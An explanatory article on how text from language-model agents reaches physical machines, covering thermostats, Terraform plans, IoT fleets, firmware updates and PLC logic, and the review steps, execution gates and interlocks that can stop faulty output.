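# How text written by AI models reaches physical machines, and where it can be checked

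## How a line of text ends in a movement

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People use these models to write letters and summaries, but also text that machines read, such as settings for cloud services, programs for factory equipment, instructions for laboratory robots and machine tools, and firmware, the stored program that operates a device's hardware directly. Operational technology, or OT, is the engineering term for computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Any such system ends in an actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical change, such as a valve, motor, heater or relay. The controller is the computer that drives actuators directly, usually on a fixed time cycle.

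A model's output is a string of characters that does nothing until another program accepts it as input. With a plain chatbot, a person passes it on by reading the answer, copying it into an editor and pressing a button.

That person may not be needed when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools, see the results and continue without a new human instruction. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the operation and sends back the result, because "the model never runs anything on its own". After receiving the result, the model either makes another request or stops.

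For most tools, the developer's own application carries out the model's request, so it can check the request first. Anyone who connects a model to a machine will want that chance. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation is usually complete by the time the application receives the response.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by revising its program and trying again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes how developers can mark a result as an error, which the model reads before it continues. This is mostly helpful, because the agent can correct a misspelled device name on its second try. But an agent may submit many revised versions in an afternoon, and the check has to be right about all of them, not just once as it does for a person who pastes in a single program. If a check catches 90% of faulty versions and its misses are independent, the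 probability that it misses at least one of ten faulty versions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### The chain and what each step can refuse

Five stages usually connect the text to the movement: a parser, a compiler or planner, delivery, the controller and the actuator. Real systems merge some stages and repeat others, but this order is close enough to be useful.

A person or another program can reject the text before it is parsed. The parser then turns the characters into named fields and values. It can reject text that breaks the rules of the format or puts a word where a number belongs, but it cannot check whether the number is sensible. If the text is a program, a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular processor. If the text declares a desired state, a planner compares that state with the present one and works out the steps between them. The compiler or planner can reject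 text that parsed correctly, such as a program whose parts are incompatible or a desired state that would require deleting a protected item.

Delivery carries the result to the device. It can fail if a password, a valid signature or a physical key is missing. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the standard industrial computer that reads sensors and sets actuators in a repeated cycle. Many models block new programs while their key is in the "Run" position. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its 2023 guide to OT security that the key stay in that position unless someone is actively programming the device.

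Text begins to affect the physical process at the controller. In closed-loop control, as NIST describes it, a sensor measures some property, and the controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and sends the actuator a command based on the difference. In an open loop the controller follows established settings, and in manual mode people control the process. A controller can apply a bounds check, which tests whether every commanded value stays within limits set in advance for that device. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, which are too short for human approval inside most loops, so a person has to approve the text before the controller uses it. The actuator's own limits are physical, so a valve at its end stop can go no further regardless of the signal.

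The information available for a check changes between the text and the machine. Early on, a reviewer can read the whole text and ask what it is for, but often has no current reading from the machine. At the actuator, a sensor can measure the water temperature, but the reason for heating the water is no longer available.

### One room at 21 degrees

Home Assistant is a home-automation program that typically runs on a small computer in the house. Its users can set a room's temperature in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and Home Assistant's *Set thermostat target temperature* gives the form:

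```yaml
action: climate.set_temperature
target:
  entity_id: climate.living_room
data:
  temperature: 21
```

A resident can type this by hand, or a model can produce the same effect with a tool call. *Anthropic*, Home Assistant's page on connecting Claude models, explains that the resident chooses which devices the model can access. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the built-in interface for models offers no administrative tasks, and the program checks the model's arguments against a schema, a description of the fields a tool takes and their types.

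Some thermostats take a single target temperature, and others take a range with an upper and a lower limit. Since version 2024.10, Home Assistant has rejected any call that gives a device the wrong kind of target, with a message about the incorrect parameter (*Additional validation in Climate set temperature*, 2024). Before that, the software for each make of device had to do this check itself.

If the call passes, it reaches the controller, which in this house is a software thermostat of the kind that Home Assistant's *Generic Thermostat* documents. It reads a temperature sensor and turns a heater switch on and off. By default it offers set points from 7 to 35 °C, but the owner can narrow that range, and the longest example in the documentation allows only 15 to 21 °C. An error that turned 21 into 210 would fall outside both ranges, while one that produced 31 would fall outside only the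 narrower one.

With a target of 21 degrees and the default tolerance of 0.3, the heater switches on when the room drops below 20.7 and off when it reaches 21.3. The owner can also set a minimum running time and a minimum rest between runs. So one line of text leads to repeated switching commands that nobody wrote, for as long as the target stays set.

The switch might be a relay box like the one described in Resideo's *BDR91 Wireless Relay Box*, which switches valves, pumps or boilers by radio. An installer first has to pair it with its controller, and it does not communicate with equipment that uses other frequencies or protocols, so commands from unpaired or incompatible equipment fail at the delivery step. If the signal gets through, a contact closes and the boiler fires.

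The boiler has its own controls. The National Board's *Operating Controls*, a guide for boiler inspectors, describes two on a hot-water boiler. The operating control cycles the burner to keep the water at a steady temperature. The high-limit control should never act under normal conditions, but it must stop the burner if the operating control fails. The boiler code on the Wisconsin Legislature's website requires both on every automatically fired hot-water boiler, and the high-limit control must be built so that it can't be set above the boiler's maximum. Wisconsin DSPS, the state's safety department, requires each limit control to have its own sensing element and switch, so one broken sensor should not disable both controls.

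The settings vary a little. An example in the trade magazine Plumbing & Mechanical puts the operating control at 180 °F (82 °C) and the limit at 210 °F (99 °C), while the Wisconsin department gives 200 °F (93 °C) as the usual limit. In the basic version the burner restarts once the water cools, and a fault could repeat itself for weeks with nobody the wiser. North Carolina Department of Labor's *High Limit Controls* (2005) therefore requires a manual reset: after a trip, the boiler stays off until somebody goes and looks. (The house is a composite. The relay runs on 230-volt mains and the boiler rules are American.)

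This cut-out is the last barrier, and it responds only to the temperature of the water. It will not trip when a living room reaches 31 °C, or when a command turns the heating off in January and lets the pipes freeze.

### Four kinds of check

Four kinds of barrier can stand between a line of text and a movement, and they fail in different ways. In review, a person or a second program judges a proposed change before it takes effect. A sandbox is an isolated or simulated environment where text can run without reaching the real machine. An execution gate sits on the only path to the machine and blocks anything unauthorised. An interlock is a protection built into the machine that works regardless of what the software commands.

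| | Who or what decides | When | On what information | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A person or a second program | Before the change takes effect | The text, plus any explanation or test results that come with it | Depends on the procedure: the change waits, or goes ahead by default |
| Sandbox | Nobody; it produces results for someone to judge | Before the real run | The behaviour of a simulated or isolated copy | There is no evidence, and the real machine stays as it was |
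| Execution gate | A program that applies a rule or looks for a valid authorisation | At the moment of sending | The command, its sender and the permissions on file | The command does not pass |
| Interlock | A device in the machine | While the machine runs | A physical measurement, such as water temperature | It asks nobody; a well-designed one also stops the machine when its own sensor fails |

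The last column deserves the most attention. If a change goes ahead after an hour of silence from the reviewer, the procedure only notifies the reviewer. Review needs a gate to enforce it if it is meant to stop anything. A gate without review lets through whatever its rule allows, sensible or not. Both review and sandboxing are also weakened by limits, some of them mathematical, on what anyone can establish about a program before it runs.

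In the house, the list of devices open to the model acts as an execution gate for the model, which can control only the devices on the list. A resident provides review by reading through a new automation before saving it. The high-limit control is an interlock. Its industrial counterpart is the safety instrumented system, which NIST describes as a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Such a system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that it keeps working if they fail.

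The house has no separate environment for testing commands. Home Assistant has a page for trying out an action, but the action runs on the resident's actual devices, so testing a command to turn on the heating can light the boiler.

### The layers of a plant

In a factory or waterworks, the chain spans several networks. Engineers commonly describe the layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the machinery upwards. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, puts field devices (sensors and actuators) at Level 0 and local controllers such as PLCs at Level 1. Level 2 supervises a single process or production line and includes the screens operators use to run it. Level 3 supervises the whole site and keeps its historical data. Levels 4 and 5 are the enterprise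 and business networks.

CISA places predictive machine-learning models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Text from a language model at those upper levels must cross several boundaries to reach the machinery, and it can be checked and stopped at each one. For AI closer to the machinery, CISA and the other agencies advise measures including testing outside production, keeping a human in the loop and having conventional control to fall back on.

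The levels describe networks, but people also move text by hand. An engineer who copies control logic from a chatbot into a programming workstation moves it past most of those boundaries in a minute. In a house the layers hardly exist, because the program that exchanges text with the model and the program that switches the heater can run on the same small computer.

### Settings, logic and jobs

Text for machines comes in three forms, and the form affects what a check has to cover.

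Standing configuration describes how things should be until somebody changes it. For example, Home Assistant reads the thermostat's permitted range from a file at startup. Infrastructure-as-code applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its text files declare which servers, networks and services should exist, and a tool then creates or deletes them to match. An error in configuration can have no effect at first. Raising the upper limit from 21 to 35 doesn't warm a room until someone sets the thermostat to 35, perhaps a year later. The useful check is to compare the old state with the new one, including what the new one permits.

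Logic that runs continuously, like the program in a PLC, repeatedly reads its inputs and sets its outputs. A reviewer has to consider every combination of inputs that might occur, including the one during a power cut.

A job runs once from beginning to end. A laboratory protocol is a job, and so is a program in G-code, the line-by-line language that tells a machine tool where and how fast to move. Because a job has an end, someone can simulate all of it beforehand, provided the simulation resembles the machine and the material.

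The same text can be a job or standing logic, depending on what triggers it. An action that sets a thermostat is a job when run by itself. Home Assistant's documentation also shows a timer running this action at 22:30 to lower the living room to 18 degrees. The action is then standing logic, and it will run every night whether or not anyone remembers writing it.

### What another command can undo

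An effect is reversible if a later command can restore the earlier state without too much time, effort or money. Lowering a thermostat from 21 to 18 °C is reversible because someone can raise it again and the room will warm up within hours. Cutting away metal or mixing a sample with the wrong reagent is irreversible.

Restoring the text does not necessarily undo its effects. An operator may restore an old configuration file in seconds and use it to recreate a deleted server, but the file does not contain the data that was on the server. The harm can also depend on how long a command stays in effect. Turning off the heating in January is a nuisance if it lasts an hour but may burst the pipes if it lasts a week. The command is the same in both cases, so checking the command alone cannot distinguish them.

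Home Assistant has its programmers label each tool they offer to a model. The labels record whether the tool only reads, whether it is "destructive", and whether calling it a second time has any further effect. If the programmer declares nothing, the defaults sensibly describe the least safe case. But "destructive" covers any tool that can change or remove something that already exists, so it applies to both a harmless change of set point and a permanent deletion. The labels also only inform the model's choice of when to call a tool, and don't prevent it from making a call.

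When a command's effect is reversible, an operator can reasonably let the command run, watch the result and undo it, as long as the undo command can still reach the device. When the effect is irreversible, the check has to happen before the movement or be built into the machine.

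## How cloud configuration and firmware reach devices

Much of the equipment in a modern building or factory takes its settings from servers that the owner rents from a cloud company. A model can therefore affect a boiler by editing a text file that configures a database, even if none of the model's tools mentions boilers. Infrastructure-as-code tools, which apply such files, can list the changes before making them, so this step is a convenient place to catch mistakes.

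### From the file to the cloud

Terraform, HashiCorp's widely used tool for configuring cloud services, reads a file in which each block declares one resource, such as a server, a database or a stored value. Plug-ins translate the blocks into calls to the cloud company's API, the interface programs use to create, change and delete resources in an account.

Terraform also needs a record of what it has already made. HashiCorp's *State* describes the state file, which links each block to a real object. If a block declares a server, the file holds the ID that the cloud company gave the server and a copy of its settings. It also lists which objects depend on others. By default the file is stored on the user's own computer, and if it is lost, the links are lost too. HashiCorp recommends shared storage, which can include a lock to keep two people or agents from changing the same objects at once.

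This design makes it easy to request a deletion by accident. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that if an object is in the state file but its block is no longer in the configuration, Terraform plans to destroy the object. So if a model rewrites a 400-line file and leaves out one such block, the new file requests a deletion even though it is still valid.

That would show up in the plan step. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the current condition of the objects, then compares the configuration with the recorded state, and proposes the changes that would make the objects match the file. Nothing in the account changes yet. Reading the objects can be slow in a large account, so some users skip it and rely on the recorded state, at the risk of an incomplete or incorrect plan.

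The apply step makes the changes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* documents two main ways to run it. Without a saved plan, Terraform creates a new one and waits for a person to approve it, unless the user has chosen auto-approve. With a saved plan, it makes the listed changes without prompting, because passing the file counts as approval. If prompts are turned off and the user has supplied neither a saved plan nor the auto-approve option, the operation fails, which is the right default for an approval step.

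A saved plan lets someone review the exact changes that Terraform will make. But Terraform can't detect whether an engineer studied the plan or a script passed it along immediately, so approval has to happen elsewhere in the organisation's process. That approval has to cover the final plan, because other people may have changed the account since an earlier one was made.

### A plan as the reviewer sees it

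An invented plan for an office building's cloud account could look like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.setpoints must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "setpoints" {
      ~ address           = "setpoints.example" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (46 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_ssm_parameter.boiler_target will be updated in-place
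  ~ resource "aws_ssm_parameter" "boiler_target" {
      ~ value   = (sensitive value)
      ~ version = 4 -> (known after apply)
        # (7 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A database holds the target temperature of every room. The building's control program reads the target for the boiler water from a single stored number.

A careful reviewer can see that the change is meant to encrypt the database, which sounds like an improvement. The symbol -/+ means that Terraform cannot encrypt the existing database, so it will delete that database and create a new one. The last line counts this replacement as one addition and one destruction. HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* contains another, harmless example, in which changing one secret value forces Terraform to delete and recreate an object, and the summary reports "0 to change".

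The plan also does not show what is in the database, so the reviewer cannot tell whether it holds three years of settings or an empty test table. The new address will exist only after the apply step, so nobody can check yet that the heating program will find it. The screen does not show whether the boiler target is going from 60 °C to 65 °C or to 95 °C. The 46 hidden attributes may include whether the database is protected from deletion and whether the cloud company will make a last backup.

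Terraform hides the boiler target only on the screen. The saved plan file contains sensitive values in plain text, so anyone who stores plan files has to guard them like passwords. Terraform can also print the file in a form that other programs can read, so a program could check that the target is within bounds even though the human reviewer never sees it.

### Rules, protected objects and separate credentials

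HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, can check each plan against rules the owner has written. A rule might reject any plan that deletes a database or sets the boiler target above 80 °C. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* lists three enforcement levels for rules written in the company's Sentinel language. An advisory rule displays a warning but does not stop the run. A soft-mandatory rule stops the run, but people with the right permission can override it. A hard-mandatory rule stops the run until someone fixes the cause, unless the owner has made the whole set of rules overridable. Anyone who relies on these rules should find out who holds the override permission and make sure that no agent's account does.

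Such rules catch only the errors that somebody anticipated. Model-written files give them plenty to catch. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) counted 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security-scanner findings per resource in these files as in human-written ones of similar size. The rules can also be bypassed unless HCP Terraform is the model's only route to the account.

Terraform users can add a line called `prevent_destroy` to a block, which makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy the object the block describes. This would have stopped the replacement above. But HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that if an edit removes the whole block, the protection goes with it and Terraform destroys the object. The line is therefore a weak defence against a model that rewrites whole files.

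The cloud company can enforce a stronger safeguard against deletion. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, introduced deletion protection for databases in 2018 and enforces it in the web console, on the command line and in the API, according to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018). While protection is on, nobody can delete the database without first switching it off in a separate operation. It is on by default for databases that users create in the console, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, but users who create databases with Terraform have to turn it on in the Terraform file.

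With this protection, the apply step in the invented example would fail when it reached the database. By then it might have changed the boiler target, because Terraform runs up to ten operations at a time by default. So a blocked plan can leave an account partly changed, and somebody needs to check which changes went through.

Without it, recovery depends on backups. A user who deletes a database can request a final copy and keep the automatic backups. If no final, automatic or manual copy exists, AWS advises contacting its support team immediately, since recovery may be possible for up to six days.

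The third documented check concerns passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* explains how HCP Terraform can obtain temporary credentials that are valid only for one plan or apply. The owner can set up a separate role for each step. In an example from AWS, the planning role can read everything in the account but change nothing.

Separating the planning role from the apply step suits agents well. An agent with only the planning role can revise its file fifty times without changing a server, so the check has to be right only about the version that somebody sends to the apply step. The planning role is read-only, but it can still be harmful because wide read access can expose secrets.

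### Fleets that follow a desired state

Cloud configuration affects actuators most directly through fleets, which are groups of connected devices that one owner manages together. Owners usually manage a fleet with a method similar to infrastructure-as-code, applied to devices instead of servers.

AWS keeps a record called a shadow for each device. An app writes a desired value into the shadow, such as 21 °C. The service compares this with the value the device last reported and sends the difference. The device changes its setting and reports the new value. If the device was offline, it receives the desired value when it reconnects, so a change approved on Friday can move a valve on Monday, in conditions the reviewer did not consider. Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Each has a version number so the device can ignore older ones, but only if its firmware compares the numbers.

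Microsoft's *Automatic IoT device and module management* describes a similar service for whole fleets. In its example, the configuration sets the water in a building's chiller to a temperature of 66 and a pressure of 28, with no units. A setting of 66 means 19 °C on a device that uses Fahrenheit, but water hot enough to scald on one that uses Celsius. The bounds check therefore has to be in the device or in a program that has the device's details.

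A target condition determines which devices receive the setting. It can be a query, such as all chillers of model 4000x, or an asterisk for every device. The service applies a new configuration shortly after somebody creates it, then checks for more matching devices every five minutes. It sends later edits to all targeted devices immediately. If two configurations conflict, the one with the higher priority number applies.

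The condition that selects devices can matter more to a reviewer than the temperature setting. Changing it from one building to an asterisk alters so little text that the edit looks minor when the old and new versions are compared. A better check would run the query first and report that the edit raises the number of chillers affected from 12 to 3,000. Deleting the configuration afterwards does not reliably undo the change. Each device takes the settings of the next configuration that applies to it, and if there is none, the service removes the setting without restoring the old value.

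The same method applies to computers at the edge of a plant, which receive software from the cloud and run it close to the machinery. An AWS infrastructure-as-code template can set how fast a new configuration spreads across a fleet of these computers. Microsoft also has automatic deployments for edge computers, and its device configurations can change settings, install software and update firmware. So a text file in the business network can lead to new code several layers further down, near the PLCs.

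### Direct commands and stopped services

A desired state is meant to last. For an immediate action, such as turning on a fan, Microsoft recommends a direct method, a command the device should answer straight away. According to Microsoft's *Examine device management using direct methods in Azure IoT Hub*, each call goes to a single device, although a job can send it to many, and anyone with permission to connect to the service may send one. If an agent should be able to read the temperature but not start the fan, its requests therefore need to pass a more restrictive check before they reach the service.

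Direct commands and desired states have in common that somebody named a device and a value. A bounds check can examine both.

Many failures of connected equipment involve no command. In the invented plan, Terraform deletes the database of room temperatures, and the heating program can no longer look up its targets. No line of the plan mentions a radiator valve, and a bounds check on valve commands won't catch the problem because no valve command is sent. The result depends on whether each device keeps its last setting, returns to a default, or stops when its service disappears. Keeping the last setting is fine for a warm office on a mild day, but a pump that somebody had started for ten minutes would keep running.

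The thermostat in the house keeps working when the internet fails because its control program runs in the house. Owners of other equipment can learn whether it would do the same only by asking the manufacturer or by disconnecting a device and watching. The disconnection test takes little effort and is worth doing before any agent receives permission to delete cloud services. A reviewer also needs a list of the services each device depends on, and Terraform does not keep one for devices outside its configuration.

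### From source code to a switched pin

Firmware reaches the device as a program instead of a setting. The compiler produces an image, a single file that contains the whole program. When the image runs, it controls the hardware through registers, which are memory addresses wired to the chip's circuits. For example, writing a 1 to a particular bit of a register raises the voltage on a pin, which switches a relay and turns on a heater.

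On some boards the relay closes when the bit is 0 instead of 1. Source code written for one kind of board compiles without errors for the other, but the heater then runs whenever it should be off. *EMBEDGYM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists inverted pins among the errors that can remain in code that compiles successfully. In its baseline test, 19.9% of the model-written firmware that compiled failed when it ran.

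After compilation, the manufacturer's build system computes a hash of the firmware image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image changes. The system signs the image or its hash with a private key that only the manufacturer should hold. The device has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot make one. The image can then travel over any network, even an untrusted one.

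The device checks the firmware image when it starts. MCUboot is an open-source bootloader, the small program that runs before the main firmware. MCUboot's *Bootloader* specifies a header with the image's size and version, followed by the image and then by records that can include its hash and signature. The bootloader recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and starts the firmware only if the image passes.

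A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, not that the code is sensible. The firmware with the inverted heater pin gets a valid signature just as the correct version does, and every device in the fleet will accept it. If the manufacturer's build system signs whatever compiles, and an agent can submit code to it, the signature shows only that the code came through that system. Review and testing have to come before signing, so that the signing key works as an execution gate that enforces them.

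### The second image and the watchdog

A device with room for only one firmware image has no earlier version to return to if a new image does not start. The bootloader MCUboot therefore normally divides the memory into two slots. The primary slot holds the running firmware, and the secondary slot holds the new image. At the next start, the bootloader checks the new image, swaps the two and runs the new one on trial. The new firmware can test itself and mark itself "OK" if the tests pass. If it has not done so by the next restart, the bootloader swaps the old image back.

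Manufacturers can configure MCUboot less cautiously. They can make the first swap to a new firmware image permanent, so MCUboot never reverts it, or they can overwrite the old image, which is simpler but leaves no old image to restore.

The trial works only if the device restarts. Firmware that crashes may restart the device by itself, but firmware that hangs can leave the heater on indefinitely. A watchdog timer prevents this by using a hardware counter that resets the processor when it reaches zero. Working firmware sets the counter back to its starting value every second or so. If the firmware hangs, the counter runs out, the device restarts and the bootloader restores the old image.

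Both mechanisms depend on what the programmer chose to test. The firmware with the inverted pin starts normally and resets the watchdog on time. It may well also mark itself "OK", unless the self-test turns on the heater and checks that the temperature rises.

Repeated updates also wear out the flash memory that holds the images, because each erasure degrades it slightly. MCUboot's documentation gives an example of memory that survives 10,000 erasures, with an image of 150 kilobytes and a temporary area of 4 kilobytes for the swap. Each update erases the temporary area about 37.5 times, so the memory reaches its specified limit after 10,000 / 37.5, or about 267 updates. A manufacturer would take decades to issue that many, but an agent that tests 20 versions a day on a real device would reach the limit in about two weeks. A temporary area of 16 kilobytes raises the limit to about 1,067 updates,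 and testing in a simulator avoids the wear altogether.

### A faulty image and 10,000 devices

Signature checks, watchdogs and rollback can all miss a fault, so manufacturers often release a firmware image to a small part of the fleet first. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 devices and the first batch is a random 1% of them.

| Share of devices on which the image fails | Failures if all 10,000 receive it at once | Average failures in a first batch of 100 | Chance that the first batch shows no failure |
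|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 5 | About 0.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 0.5 | About 60% |

Staging works very well against a fault that affects every device, because it breaks 100 heaters instead of 10,000. It is much less useful against a rare fault. If the image fails on one device in 200, the first batch will more often than not show no failures, and the release to the other 9,900 devices will break about 50 of them. Staging also helps only if the fault appears while somebody is still watching. A heating fault that occurs only below freezing will not show up in a July test, however large the batch. If the 100 devices are all in the manufacturer's own offices, they are also not a random sample.

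The speed of a release matters as much as its batch size. AWS's *Specify job configurations by using the Amazon IoT Jobs API* gives a default limit of 1,000 devices per minute, so an owner who keeps the default can reach a fleet of 10,000 devices in ten minutes. The owner can add a rule that cancels the release automatically. In the documentation's example, once 100 devices have finished, the service cancels the release if at least 20% of the completed updates have failed.

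Suppose that each device needs five minutes to install the image and report back, and that every one fails. At 1,000 devices per minute, the hundredth report arrives after 5.1 minutes, when the service has already contacted 5,100 devices. At 50 per minute, the starting rate in another of AWS's examples, the hundredth report arrives after seven minutes and the service has contacted 350. The same cancellation rule thus saves 4,900 devices in the first case and 9,650 in the second. (The rule would be no help with the fault that affects one device in 20, because 5% never reaches the 20% threshold.)

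The cancellation rule also relies on the devices' own reports. A device that installs the image correctly and then overheats a room will normally report success. For firmware that drives actuators, the owner should compare a physical measurement, such as room temperature or running time, between the updated devices and the rest, and wait long enough for a difference to appear. I don't expect an hour to be enough for a heating system.

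### Update duties in the EU and for vehicles

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is one of two sets of rules that now make parts of this practice a legal duty. It covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, and it entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act's update duties apply from 11 December 2027.

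From that date, manufacturers must distribute security updates securely, without delay and, in most cases, free of charge. They must support a product for at least five years, unless it is expected to be in use for less time. Where technically feasible, security updates must come separately from new functions, which should also make them easier to review. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out or postpone them. The act's recitals make an exception for products whose users would not expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A factory can therefore keep reviewing updates itself before they reach its machines.

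Road vehicles come under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for up to three years, and must protect updates against tampering. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state. To catch an update that installs correctly but makes the brakes worse, the regulation relies on the manufacturer, which must assess beforehand whether the update affects systems the vehicle needs for safe operation.

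## How control logic reaches industrial machinery

Plant engineers rarely change a PLC's firmware. They write a separate control program that runs on top of it, which they can replace in minutes. This program determines when each pump, valve and motor operates, so an error in it can reach the machinery within one cycle.

### One cycle of a pump

Aaron Dahlen of the electronics distributor DigiKey lists the steps of the cycle in Control Design's *AI is coming for PLC programming, but not how you think*. The PLC reads the inputs, runs the user's program, sets the outputs and then does housekeeping. It usually reads the inputs only once per cycle, so if the water level changes while the program is running, the program won't use the new value until the next cycle, typically milliseconds later.

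Engineers write the program in the languages of IEC 61131-3, an international standard. Ladder diagrams resemble electrical circuit drawings, function block diagrams join boxes with lines, and sequential function charts show a process as a series of steps. Structured Text looks like ordinary program code. Tim Hider of Mitsubishi Electric told Control Design that AI is making Structured Text more popular, because models generate and interpret it more easily than diagrams. But a large share of engineers still work mainly in diagrams, according to *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, a 2026 white paper from CODESYS, whose programming software works with many makes of PLC. Some engineers who review a model's output will therefore be reading a language they use less often than diagrams.

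Suppose a pump fills a tank, and `Level` gives the water level in percent:

```
IF Level < 30.0 THEN Run := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF Level > 80.0 THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
IF NOT SensorOK THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
IF Overload     THEN Run := FALSE; END_IF;
PumpMotor := Run AND AutoMode;
```

The first line starts the pump when the tank is less than 30% full, and the second stops it above 80%. Between those levels, neither line applies and `Run` keeps its value from the previous cycle, so the pump doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. The third line stops the pump if the level sensor reports a fault, and the fourth stops it if the motor draws too much current. The last line switches the motor on only if `Run` is true and the operator has selected automatic mode.

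If a model moves the overload line to the top, then when the tank is low and the motor is overloaded, the program sets `Run` to false and, one line later, back to true. The motor keeps running until it burns out or its own breaker trips. The program still compiles, and the edit looks like tidying. Model checking, which searches a program's possible states for a forbidden one, could find this error if somebody had written down the rule that an overloaded pump must stop.

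The five lines don't show whether the pump fills the tank or empties it, so a reviewer also needs the plant's drawings. In a drainage pit, the same program would switch the pump off as the water rose past 80% and run it dry below 30%.

### From the workstation to the running plant

The program starts on an engineering workstation, a computer running the PLC maker's software. The compiler checks names and types. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can then check the program against the company's own rules. CODESYS offers more than 100 configurable rules.

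Simulation is an optional next step. In Rockwell Automation's software, an engineer can send the project to an emulator called Logix Echo or download it directly to a controller. An emulator runs the code but has no real water to measure, so somebody has to supply plausible levels. A machine simulation can also supply them. On 3 December 2026, CODESYS (2026) released an interface that connects the application on its controller to a machine simulation.

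CISA and its partner agencies recommend testing AI systems in operational technology (OT) in stages, and the same order suits control programs. Operators would start with quick, crude tests, then use realistic equipment outside production. This second stage includes hardware-in-the-loop testing, where the real controller runs against simulated machinery. They would test in the plant only after these stages.

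The download replaces the program in the controller. Many PLCs have a key switch with the positions "Run", "Program" and "Remote". "Run" often blocks new programs. In "Program", the controller stops running its program, and its outputs go to a state the engineer chose beforehand, often off. In "Remote", software can change the mode and load a program over the network. An AI agent cannot turn the key, so the switch can serve as an execution gate, but only if somebody turns it back to "Run" after the last download.

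During commissioning, engineers check that each sensor's signal reaches the right input and that each motor turns the right way when the program runs on the real machinery. They often test with water in the pipes before using any chemicals. They may also force a variable, which means fixing its value regardless of what the sensor or program produces. If an engineer forces `SensorOK` to true for a test and forgets to release it, the third line of the pump program no longer provides any protection.

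Change management covers the years after commissioning. A typical procedure records the reason for a change, the equipment it affects, the person who approved it and a copy of the old program. It should also compare the program in the controller with the approved version, because someone could download a different file after the approval. For AI systems that only make recommendations, CISA suggests putting those recommendations through the plant's existing procedure. That seems right, since a faulty pump program does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

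### The separate safety system

For the tank, the safety instrumented system could be a float switch at 95% and a separate safety controller that cuts the pump's power. This controller never reads `Run`, so no edit to the five lines can disable it. Designers usually wire such a circuit so that the pump runs only while current flows through the circuit, which means a broken wire stops the pump.

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, grades each safety function by how often it may fail when the plant needs it. The average probability of failure is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at level 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at level 2. Suppose the control program lets the tank fill too high once every ten years, and the float switch and its circuit fail to stop it once in 200 times. The tank then overflows about once in 2,000 years. If a careless rewrite of the program makes it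 overfill the tank every year, the tank overflows about once in 200 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. The control program therefore still needs a proper review.

Like the boiler's cut-out, the float switch responds to only one hazard, so it will not stop a pump that is adding the wrong chemical.

Some vendors don't let their assistants change this system. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot* states that the assistant can explain safety-related code and device configuration but cannot modify them. This restriction is easiest to trust when the safety logic runs on its own hardware. But since October 2026, CODESYS's deployment tool has supported safety software on general-purpose processors, including in virtual form. An owner who chooses this should find out which computers, accounts and networks the safety program shares with the ordinary control program.

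### Assistants that stop at the project file

Most large PLC makers now include a language model in their engineering software. The products differ most in the last step the model can perform.

WAGO's assistant has the most limited access to the engineer's project. WAGO (2026) describes a chat window inside the CODESYS software that can receive the project's structure, error messages and list of libraries, but not its source code. The engineer pastes code in and copies the answer out, so a person handles every line. WAGO advises customers to test all output before using it in production. It also prohibits uses that require continuous fault-free operation and in which a failure could directly endanger life, such as in nuclear power plants.

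Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. The agent works directly on projects in TIA Portal, the company's engineering software. It splits a task into steps, checks its results against the project's requirements and repeats the work until it is ready for an engineer to review. In June, Siemens enabled the agent to read electrical design files and to generate a complete project from a plain-language description of a machine. The company reports "up to 80 percent higher solution quality" but does not define quality in either announcement, so independent benchmarks of PLC code are a better guide.

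Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* has functions for text and ladder code, tests, operator screens, drive settings, and hardware and network configuration, but not for downloading to a controller. The drive settings still deserve careful review because they can include torque limits. If the agent edits one, it changes a protection that the rest of the program may rely on.

Siemens tells engineers to check the generated code and does not guarantee that it is correct, according to *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, from the training site Antomatix. To test the agent, Antomatix planted the line `Run := Start AND Stop`, which should have ended in `AND NOT Stop`. The line is valid code, but it runs the motor only while the start and stop signals are both on.

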